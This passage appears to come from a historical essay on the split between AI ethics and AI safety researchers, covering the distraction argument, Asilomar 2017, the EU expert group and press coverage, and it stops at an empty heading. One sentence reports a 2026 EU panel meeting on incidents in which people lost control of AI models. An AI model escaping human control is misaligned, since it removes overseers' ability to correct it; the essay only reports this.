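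Another reply is that some remedies serve both aims. Chapters of the White House report and the panel on interpretability in Montreal had already given examples. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If AI weakens a society's ability to respond to a pandemic or a war, for instance, then someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on present harms. But the two agendas overlap only in part. Removing racial bias from a dataset may do nothing to stop a capable machine from resisting its operators, so people still have to choose which problem to work on.

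The oldest reply is that an improbable disaster can still be worth working on. Dafoe and Russell compare Etzioni's position to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity is useful. They also recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

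The reasoning behind this reply is a multiplication. The expected benefit of a piece of safety research is roughly

$$p \times L \times r$$

where p is the probability of the disaster if nobody does the research, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of the probability that the research would remove. For extinction L is enormous, so even a small p can justify a budget. Calo accepts this in principle. He disputes how large p is and therefore how large the budget should be.

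Ng's argument about Mars is harder to answer this way because he says he doesn't know how to work productively on the problem. That means r is close to zero, so the product is small however large the loss. A good answer to Ng would be an example of useful research. Dietterich's project on systems that notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help may be one, although it would also be useful for existing systems. This arithmetic can show whether safety research would justify taking resources from other work, but not whether it actually takes any.

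### The argument in numbered steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that critics have made the distraction argument mainly in the media, and they reconstruct it so that philosophers can check it. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
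- It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the only question is whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

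Swoboda and colleagues find most of the distraction argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction risk. Executives signed a 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics and politicians, and executives in industries such as tobacco and oil have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, because regulators may choose different rules depending on which kind of harm they fear.

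Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Readers can check the reasoning for themselves, though, and its main weakness is its narrow scope. All four effects come from the debate of 2023 and 2024. Crawford's complaint in 2016 was about conferences and research money, and the reconstructed argument has no premise about either. Someone could accept every criticism that Swoboda and colleagues make and still believe that bias researchers lost conference slots or grants to people who studied superintelligence. Extinction risk could also distract from present harm in ways other than these four, so refuting them doesn't refute the claim that it distracts.

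### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the argument, and cites Crawford and Calo's article as an early source of the worry. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned people to four groups. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about the existential risks of AI, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

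All participants then rated which harms AI could cause, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter, with some differences between studies. If the distraction argument is right about ordinary readers, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows the effects of those headlines, with an asterisk marking results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

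| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction and fits the reply that concern can grow overall. One result from the second study did point towards distraction: readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). It didn't recur in the larger third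 study, where people in all groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its flat denial of distraction in their introduction and discussion, but their results are mixed, and in the results section they conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Respondents could also give every danger a high score, whereas a funder or a programme committee has to choose who gets the money or the morning session.

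Other research suggests that warnings about extinction hold the public's attention poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as losing work or damage to mental health. Writing for campaigners, they conclude that messages centred on extinction haven't mobilised people for long.

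### Why this doesn't settle what happened in 2016

Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, who can worry about a second danger while giving up almost nothing. Researchers have limited working hours, and a doctoral student who chooses a thesis on value alignment doesn't write one on credit scoring. The study's participants also had much less exposure to the subject than researchers did. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, while someone like Dietterich had spent two years at conferences where colleagues, funders and reporters kept raising it.

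The comparison group is also a problem, because by 2024 most people in the group that saw no headlines had probably already encountered both kinds of warning. In 2016 many researchers were hearing the extinction argument for the first time, and it may have changed their priorities more, in either direction. Surveys of readers cannot detect decisions made by institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right to treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

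An experiment on experts would be more relevant. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes one that examined how AI experts reacted to different arguments for AI safety. Each expert read a randomly assigned passage, taken from Russell, one of two other writers on technological danger, or an ordinary news story about AI. The same design could test the distraction argument on experts if it added a question about how they would divide a research budget between safety and bias, although the results would still come a decade late.

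Whether people believe the argument may matter more to the split between the communities than whether it is true. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. A researcher who thinks so has a reason to resent being invited to a mixed panel, even if no money or attention was ever diverted. Calo spent three days in San Juan with Bostrom, Musk and Russell in 2015 and was still making the argument years later, so meeting the other side was evidently not enough to remove the belief.

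## Asilomar 2017 and other texts that members of both groups signed

The Future of Life Institute held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. Calo again met members of the AI safety group there. Kate Crawford also attended, six months after she had complained in print about conferences on superintelligence. The attendance list in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has more than 150 names, nearly twice as many as in San Juan.

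The organisers kept the four themes from 2015, with three hours each, but changed some of the questions. The session on human-level AI now also covered how to keep future systems from "crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked", which added reliability to the agenda. The legal session, which in San Juan had begun with protecting the AI industry and consumers, was at Asilomar about making laws, treaties and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient".

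The guests were also more varied. Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch sat on a policy panel with Martin Rees, an astronomer who had co-founded CSER. Crawford and Calo discussed law with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Meredith Whittaker attended as well. But Sweeney, Dwork, Hardt and Barocas are not on the guest list, so the conference still lacked the best-known researchers who measured bias in algorithms.

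Saturday was devoted to advanced AI, and none of its panellists sat on Friday's economics panels or Sunday's legal panels. In the afternoon Tegmark moderated a discussion of superintelligence. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) lists the nine panellists: Musk, Russell, Bostrom, Tallinn, Bart Selman, Demis Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Harris, a writer and podcaster. All nine were men, which largely fit Crawford's description of the people most worried about the subject. Their question began "If we succeed in building human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so they didn't have to debate whether that would happen. LeCun and Etzioni, who might have debated that, had been on the morning's panel, and Ng had been on Friday's panel about jobs.

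### A respectable reason to attend

The blogger Scott Alexander, a guest at the conference, suggested that the mixed programme gave sceptical AI researchers an acceptable reason to attend. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on his site Slate Star Codex, he jokes that the organisers offered people free food to talk about weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, then put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. In his telling, a sceptical researcher could tell friends that she had gone to hear about the unemployed and had merely been nearby when Musk spoke.

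There she heard eminent colleagues call for "breaking the taboo" on safety research, and the audience applauded. One speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. If many researchers are in that position, each keeps quiet because each thinks the others would laugh. Applause in a full room helps more than learning in private that one colleague agrees, because everyone sees it and sees that everyone else has seen it. Alexander called the conference "wildly successful" at creating an impression of agreement, and added that this impression was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

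Alexander was guessing at the organisers' motives, and the conference's confidentiality policy discouraged him from reporting who said what. He also sympathised with the safety researchers. Still, his account fits the outcome of the San Juan conference, which had mostly connected AI safety with mainstream AI.

This account is unflattering to the people who worked on present harms, though. If their sessions served to make the one on superintelligence look respectable, they were helping another field and getting little in return. A bias researcher who read the post would have had a fair reason to decline the next invitation, although there is no record of anyone doing so.

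In other sessions, most of the economists Alexander heard thought technology was already putting people out of work, and a few cited an estimate that each additional robot eliminated about seven American jobs. Many were enthusiastic about teaching former truck drivers to write software. Alexander wanted to ask how that would work when 30 to 50% of students fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the figure.

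### How the 23 principles were written

The conference's main product was a set of principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles.
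3. Before the conference, they surveyed the people who were coming and revised the set heavily in response.
4. At Asilomar, small groups debated the principles. They improved some, added several and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90%.

The debates in step four were livelier than the result suggests. Alexander, who thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", sat at a table where a Harvard philosopher calmly led everyone to what seemed the right answer. At other tables, some guests rolled their eyes at the project and others became very invested in it. Alexander's girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". So the guests did state their disagreements to each other, as critical bridging requires,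 but the final survey filtered out whatever they could not settle.

The threshold also gave larger groups more influence. If 150 people voted, any 16 of them could strike out a principle. AI researchers from companies and the safety community each had enough people to do that. The few guests who worked on discrimination or civil liberties would have needed others to join them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles. Five cover research issues, such as funding and avoiding a race between developers. Thirteen cover ethics and values, including safety, privacy, shared prosperity, human control and the right to an explanation when an autonomous system helps to decide a court case. The last five, on "longer-term issues", cover highly capable AI, existential risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence. The organisers thus separated near-term from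 long-term issues in the text, as they had in the timetable. None of the principles mentions bias or discrimination.

### Sentences that opponents could both sign

Under the Capability Caution principle, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on those limits. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, took this to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the sentence because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he called "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job loss. Both men signed, so the distraction argument had support among the signatories,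 who could accept the wording without resolving it.

Under another principle, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is probability times loss. The principle commits both Bostrom and Etzioni to this calculation but doesn't specify the values to use. Bostrom could put the probability at several per cent and conclude that governments should spend heavily, while Etzioni could put it near zero and conclude that they should spend almost nothing.

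The principles on values are vague in a different way. Bill Hibbard, who had been in San Juan, asks in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* how anyone can balance the values of people who compete with each other. One principle says that those who control advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. Hibbard points out that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so without more openness the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle the ambiguities well.

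Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, came closest to joining the two agendas. In comments that the institute published with the principles, he argued that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, so sharing its benefits was "very central to the safety question". This is a testable causal claim, while the principle he was discussing says only that the economic prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly.

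According to Kris Yotam Wiki's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the Asilomar principles, Romero among them. TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* reports that California endorsed the principles in 2018. Signing does not appear to have required anyone to do anything differently.

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, made a broader criticism of such documents. They examined seven public statements on AI ethics from 2015 to 2018 and coded the assumptions that recurred. The Asilomar principles were not in their sample, but OpenAI's statements were, and so were those of the fairness workshop that Hardt and Barocas had started. Greene and her or his co-authors' main findings were these:

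- The writers treat AI as inevitable, so the only ethical question left is how to design it well.
- Experts, mostly technical ones, decide what the problems are, while the public is there to be consulted and educated.
- Design decisions get close scrutiny and business decisions get almost none.
- Hardly anyone considers not building a system at all. The Toronto Declaration, which Barocas helped to draft, comes nearest, saying that companies should consider not deploying a system if its risk of discrimination is too high.

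Much of this applies to the Asilomar principles, which set conditions for developing superintelligence but give nobody the power to refuse it. The principle against racing is a partial exception because it concerns business conduct. Under it, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

The criticism applies to both communities. Greene and colleagues judged these statements against movements such as prison abolition and workplace democracy. By that standard, the fairness workshop and OpenAI looked rather similar, because both were groups of experts promising better machines.

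### From mixed programme to Beneficial AGI

The institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a third conference. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) includes the timetable. The table compares session time at all three conferences, excluding the general opening mornings of 2015 and 2017 and the meals, breaks and poster sessions of 2019.

| Subject | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
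| Jobs and the economy | 3 hours | 3 hours | 40 minutes |
| Law, policy and ethics | 3 hours | 3 hours | About 3 hours 40 minutes, mostly on AGI |
| Human-level AI and beyond: timing, safety, outcomes | 6 hours | 6 hours | About 9 hours |

The mix of AI ethics and AI safety stayed about the same for two conferences and nearly disappeared at the next. Even the 40 minutes on jobs were about what people would do if AGI made everyone unemployable. A half-hour debate covered whether near-term and long-term safety work help or hinder each other, but the four debaters came from DeepMind, Google Brain, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The timetable does not list Crawford, Calo, Whittaker or Romero.

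The organisers said they made the change to look further ahead, because new groups and conferences were already working to make present and near-future AI safe and beneficial. This sounds more like a division of labour than a quarrel, and it fits the hypothesis that separate institutions mattered more than what happened at the joint events. It also fits Alexander's theory, because by 2019 safety researchers had less need of a respectable excuse to meet.

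The 2019 conference was also more international. Alexander had noticed that Asilomar's guests were mostly American and European and had few contacts in China. The 2019 speakers included researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two people from the Chinese company Tencent.

### A ban on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. Toby Walsh, one of its main promoters, worried about what he called "stupid AI", meaning weapons that armies would soon field but that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Safety researchers had a further reason to fear an arms race, since rivals in a hurry are likely to skip safety tests. A person could support the ban for either reason alone.

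The San Juan conference may have helped the campaign for a ban. Heather Roff had spoken there about autonomous systems and the law, and Hibbard, who attended, later signed the letter. But Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in 2012, and Walsh is not in the conference photograph, so the campaign had other origins.

The campaign has not achieved its aim. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty. They were speaking at a forum that the institute sponsored with six governments, the Red Cross and others. But the coalition has lasted eleven years and has brought in humanitarian organisations with no particular interest in superintelligence.

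The Asilomar principle on the same subject is much weaker: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Someone who wants their own country to have such weapons, but not its rivals, could sign it.

### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study AI's effects and agree on good practice. Its first chairs, Eric Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, had both been on the organising committee for the San Juan conference. But their employers had their own reasons to act together, and no joint event is known to have produced the partnership.

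The board of the Partnership on AI included members of both communities, such as Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Carol Rose of the ACLU of Massachusetts. Greene and colleagues thought the arrangement was less equal than it looked, because the partnership separated "experts" from "other stakeholders". They wrote that "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them."

The staff nonetheless worked on both agendas. In 2019 the partnership published a report on the tools that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that they did not meet its minimum requirements. That year its researchers also released SafeLife, a set of simulated environments for testing whether a learning system causes damage as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Peter Eckersley, the partnership's director of research, worked on both. In January he had also taken part in a debate at the institute's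 conference in Puerto Rico about the best way for AGI to emerge.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership influenced its corporate members' attitudes.

### Two deletions in Brussels

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. No joint event led to the group's creation. The Commission chose 52 people from about 500 applicants, and VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists among them Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder and funder of organisations working on existential risk. Company employees had 23 of the seats, and Access Now, the research group AlgorithmWatch, consumer organisations and trade unions were also represented.

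The AI HLEG's December 2018 draft had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which listed conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group gave the familiar argument that even an improbable disaster can justify some research. Its members warned in the draft that the section was "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for advice. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and they were as divided on this point as the experts.

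Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that no subject caused more discussion than this one, and that members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but members disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The final text reduced the section to a footnote, which said that some members thought they were and many others found this unrealistic.

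Some prominent ethicists opposed the section. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was its main defender. Smuha confirms that members of the same stakeholder group often disagreed about AGI, so this was partly a dispute among ethicists.

Metzinger lost a second dispute. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out citizen scoring, automated facial identification, AI systems that conceal that they are AI, and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry members pressed until the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Metzinger (2019) wrote on a slide that March that there were "no non-negotiable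 Red Lines any more".

Smuha argues that no single group could dictate the result, because the members had to adopt the text by consensus and each could have published a dissent, which none did. But members who could not impose their own wording could still block wording that others proposed, and the text lost a safety priority and several ethics priorities in this way. The final guidelines do say that a system should not go ahead if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, but they list some of the proposed red lines as concerns rather than prohibitions.

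Reactions to the guidelines did not divide neatly between the two communities either. Floridi praised them as a clear benchmark in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, and also the best in the world, in an article partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström, who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

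In a second report in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same experts recommended that the EU explore binding rules, including compulsory audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's first response, its White Paper of February 2020, mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then made two of the deleted red lines law in a narrower form, banning certain kinds of social scoring and restricting live facial recognition by the police.

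The deleted long-term concerns also came back. On 9 October 2026 the European Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models, and about AI that improves itself. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was at Asilomar. Progress in AI explains the return of these concerns much better than anything the expert group wrote.

### Checking what developers claim

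*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and 58 co-authors, addresses a gap in accountability: a company can say that its system is safe, fair or respectful of privacy, but outsiders usually cannot check. It proposes ten remedies, including independent audits, shared records of incidents, and payments to outsiders who discover bias or safety faults, like the rewards software companies pay for finding security holes. Each remedy could serve either community. For example, an auditor needs access to the system and a record of how its developers built it, whether she is looking for racial bias or dangerous behaviour. Felten and Kroll had made a similar proposal for government algorithms at the fairness workshop in 2014.

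The report grew out of a workshop that OpenAI hosted in San Francisco in April 2019. At least fourteen of its authors are on the timetable for Beneficial AGI 2019, the institute's least mixed conference. Crawford, Whittaker, Hardt and Barocas are not among its authors. People from safety, security and privacy research took up fairness as one of several things to verify, so the agenda was more mixed than the authorship.

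Organisations soon did some of what the report proposed, though they might have done so without it. The Partnership on AI opened a public database of AI incidents in November 2020, and Twitter held a competition in 2021 with prizes for finding bias in an image-cropping algorithm.

### Why some coalitions kept working

The European experts never agreed about superintelligence, but they still later recommended binding rules together. They had a deadline, a coordinator and a second task, while the signatories of the Asilomar principles had no further duties to each other. The partnership's staff and the weapons campaigners also had work to continue after the signing.

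Specific demands gave signers a reason to stay in touch. A government can refuse to ban a weapon and a company can refuse an audit, so people who want either have to keep pressing. Signers had less reason to keep working together on a principle that let readers decide how large the risk was, because nobody needed to refuse it. People could also support the same specific demand for quite different reasons, as Walsh and the safety researchers did.

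Holding a joint event beforehand seems to have mattered less. The San Juan conference may have brought some signatures to the weapons letter, and a workshop led to the 2020 report, but companies created the partnership and a government created the expert group. These few cases differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence of a pattern.

In Brussels and in the Partnership on AI, the companies whose conduct was at issue were also members. Metzinger and Access Now both concluded that working alongside these companies had not given them enough power over them. Their complaint had little to do with the split between ethics and safety, since it would have been the same if nobody there had mentioned extinction.

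## How the press reported the joint events

Most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety attended neither San Juan nor Asilomar, and had to rely largely on press reports to learn what had happened. The organisers kept reporters out of San Juan. On 11 January 2015, the public received the open letter with the longer research priorities attached.

The open letter that accompanied the research priorities by Russell and colleagues is four paragraphs long and contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It mentions economics and law only in a list of fields that the research will need, and it leaves jobs, weapons and superintelligence to the attached document. This gave reporters little to write about. But Hawking and Musk had both signed the letter, and both had warned of extinction in the previous three months, so a reporter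 in a hurry could quote those warnings instead.

### The headlines of January 2015

In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) told readers of the technology site CNET that experts were working to "stave off the worst", though he put the "sociopathic supercomputer" decades away. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* contradicts the letter, in which the signatories recommended "expanded research". The warning in Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* isn't in the letter either. IT Pro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, named only one signatory.

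Some headlines were calmer, such as the news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). The University of Washington, which had two signatories, kept the letter's wording in its headline, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

The AFP story also shows what an editor can add. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the same report under the same headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Above the report were the words "Preventing a dystopian future" and a line about "a real threat to humanity", neither of which is in AFP's text.

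The articles covered more of the conference's discussions than their headlines did. The table includes a Wired report that a blog reposted as CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015).

| Outlet | Subject of the headline | Concerns in the article |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Restraining research | Mass unemployment; failures of AI that runs infrastructure; Hawking's 2014 warning |
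| Live Science | AI taking over | Employment; the ethics of autonomous machines and weapons; control; Hawking's and Musk's 2014 warnings |
| AFP | Safety | Indiscriminate weapons; liability for self-driving cars; loss of control |
| Wired, on CBN Brasil | Worried experts | An intelligence explosion; jobs; liability; unfair algorithms; market crashes |

Wired's reporter opened with Musk on stage and the prospect of doom, but then asked whether Amazon could ethically charge one community more than another for the same product. San Juan had no session on algorithmic discrimination, so on this point the article was broader than the meeting. The reporter also called San Juan an "AI ethics conference" and described both Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman as AI ethicists. This reporter, at least, used one name for the ethics and safety camps and did not set them against each other.

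### Who was to blame for the one-sided story

The headlines annoyed some of the people behind the letter. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for not interviewing anyone who had helped to write the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had focused so exclusively on superintelligence. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, said the popular press always went for "this really extreme angle", which the letter was partly meant to correct. He said people could worry about superintelligence, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

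The magazine's writer went further and accused journalists of lying. That seems too strong, since the BBC's article put unemployment before loss of control. After Musk announced his $10 million in a video where he talked about scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur", the writer had to add an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. So the headlines misdescribed the letter but were fairly close to what its most famous backer believed.

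The institute had also done much to put those names in front of reporters. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, whose writer had also signed the letter, reported that Hawking and Musk sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. Musk announced the letter to his 1.44 million Twitter followers as a call for "AI safety research", and Latin Post (2015) quoted him, so many readers got the word "safety" from him and not from the letter. The institute's own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed sample coverage from outlets including the BBC, CNET and Live Science. Krakovna may have been alarmed, but her organisation's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) cited the same outlets as evidence that the letter had made news around the world.

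Famous signatories had the same effect that July, when the institute published its letter on autonomous weapons. An intern at Human Rights Watch compiled 1,821 articles about the letter for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015). Much of the attention went to Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, and the campaign responded with a web post naming some of the prominent women who had signed. So much coverage was probably worth some distortion to a campaign that wants a treaty, but an organisation that wants economists and safety researchers to trust each other has less to gain from distorted publicity.

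### Asilomar as a story about jobs

Two years later, in February 2017, Wired reversed the emphasis with *The AI Threat Isn't Skynet. It's the End of the Middle Class*, Cade Metz's report on the Asilomar conference. The meeting was also private, but the organisers had since released videos of some talks, and a few participants were willing to be interviewed.

Metz dealt with superintelligence in a sentence or two and then turned to the economy. American manufacturing employment had peaked in 1979 while output kept rising, and most new jobs were now at the top or the bottom of the pay scale. The economist Andrew McAfee told the conference that on current trends "people are going to rise up well before the machines do". He thought better education and more entrepreneurship could reverse the decline. He said that several "rock stars" of AI research later stopped him in the hallways to tell him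 he was underestimating how fast jobs would disappear.

Oren Etzioni's quotation makes the article read as a dispute. He told Metz that he disliked discussions of superintelligence because "they're a distraction from what's real". The article quotes nobody who disagreed, although Bostrom, Russell and Musk had all been on stage, and it names only Etzioni and McAfee as speakers. It presents the 23 principles as guidelines for preventing a superintelligence from escaping, though most were about other things. Apart from a passage on whether the Trump administration might restrict AI, it also leaves out the sessions on law and ethics, which had as many hours as those on jobs.

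A reader would therefore have thought that Asilomar's main question was jobs or Skynet. Scott Alexander's account, posted on Slate Star Codex a few days earlier, described a conference at which researchers broke the taboo on discussing superintelligence. Yet the organisers' invitation to Alexander had described a single range of risks, from unemployment to drones to superintelligence. Each writer emphasised the part that struck him, and there were few other accounts to compare with theirs because the rest of the press was outside the conference.

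Researchers were already offering journalists the formula "not that threat but this one" before Metz used it. Etzioni had been saying such things for years. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes him calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Dan Weld, the other University of Washington signatory, wrote a column about "the real AI threat" for the Seattle site GeekWire, in time for the White House workshop there in May 2016. According to UW CSE (2016), Weld argued that nobody need fear machines turning on humanity, since computers have no secret motives, and that the greatest danger was people's own failure to act.

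### "The AI Wars"

Organisers also used the language of war. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute wrote about the Montreal symposium in the Huffington Post, under the title "The AI Wars: The Battle of the Human Minds to Keep Artificial Intelligence Safe". She began by deploring "media fear-mongering" about malevolent machines and, in the same sentence, announced that a battle of the AI war had already begun. She described researchers who wanted safety work as having joined a "camp", and those who didn't as "stragglers of staggering intellect".

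What follows is much more peaceful. The speakers nearly agreed about jobs, and all expected machines to improve by increments rather than in the single dramatic "event" of so many news stories. Conn warned readers that she had grouped the remarks by topic, so they may not appear in the order they were made. This is a sensible way to write up six hours of talk, but it can suggest direct exchanges that may never have occurred.

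She drew the battle lines between people like Shane Legg, who wanted to start safety research early, and sceptics like Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Cynthia Dwork, the one leading fairness researcher on the panels, does not appear in the Huffington Post version. The "war" was therefore between AI researchers who disagreed about timing, and someone who worked on biased advertising would not have been on either side.

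### Famous names and government documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos studies the part that celebrities played in the public debate about AI. He draws on expert studies, the branch of social science that examines how people come to count as authorities. He calls figures like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because the press extended their established standing in physics or business to AI, where their knowledge was questionable. Galanos goes through the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 in order, shows how statements in the press built on one another, and follows them into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. He finds few actual AI experts in the debate and recommends that governments bring more of them in.

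This description fits the 2015 headlines well. It fits the letter itself less well, because many leading AI researchers had signed it, though the headlines didn't mention them.

The more important claim is that press coverage carried the warnings into government. A chronology can establish that officials took up the subject after the warnings appeared, but more evidence is needed to show that the warnings changed a decision. Two of the best-documented cases suggest they did not. The White House report of 2016 gave superintelligence little weight in current policy, and the EU's expert group reduced long-term risks to a footnote. Press attention may have led officials in Washington and Brussels to discuss extinction without much effect on their policies.

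In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos arranged the competing groups along a spectrum from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians". The two ends correspond to Wired's two conference reports. A researcher who measures racial bias has no obvious place on this spectrum, and the statistics show the same gap.

### What the newspapers covered, in numbers

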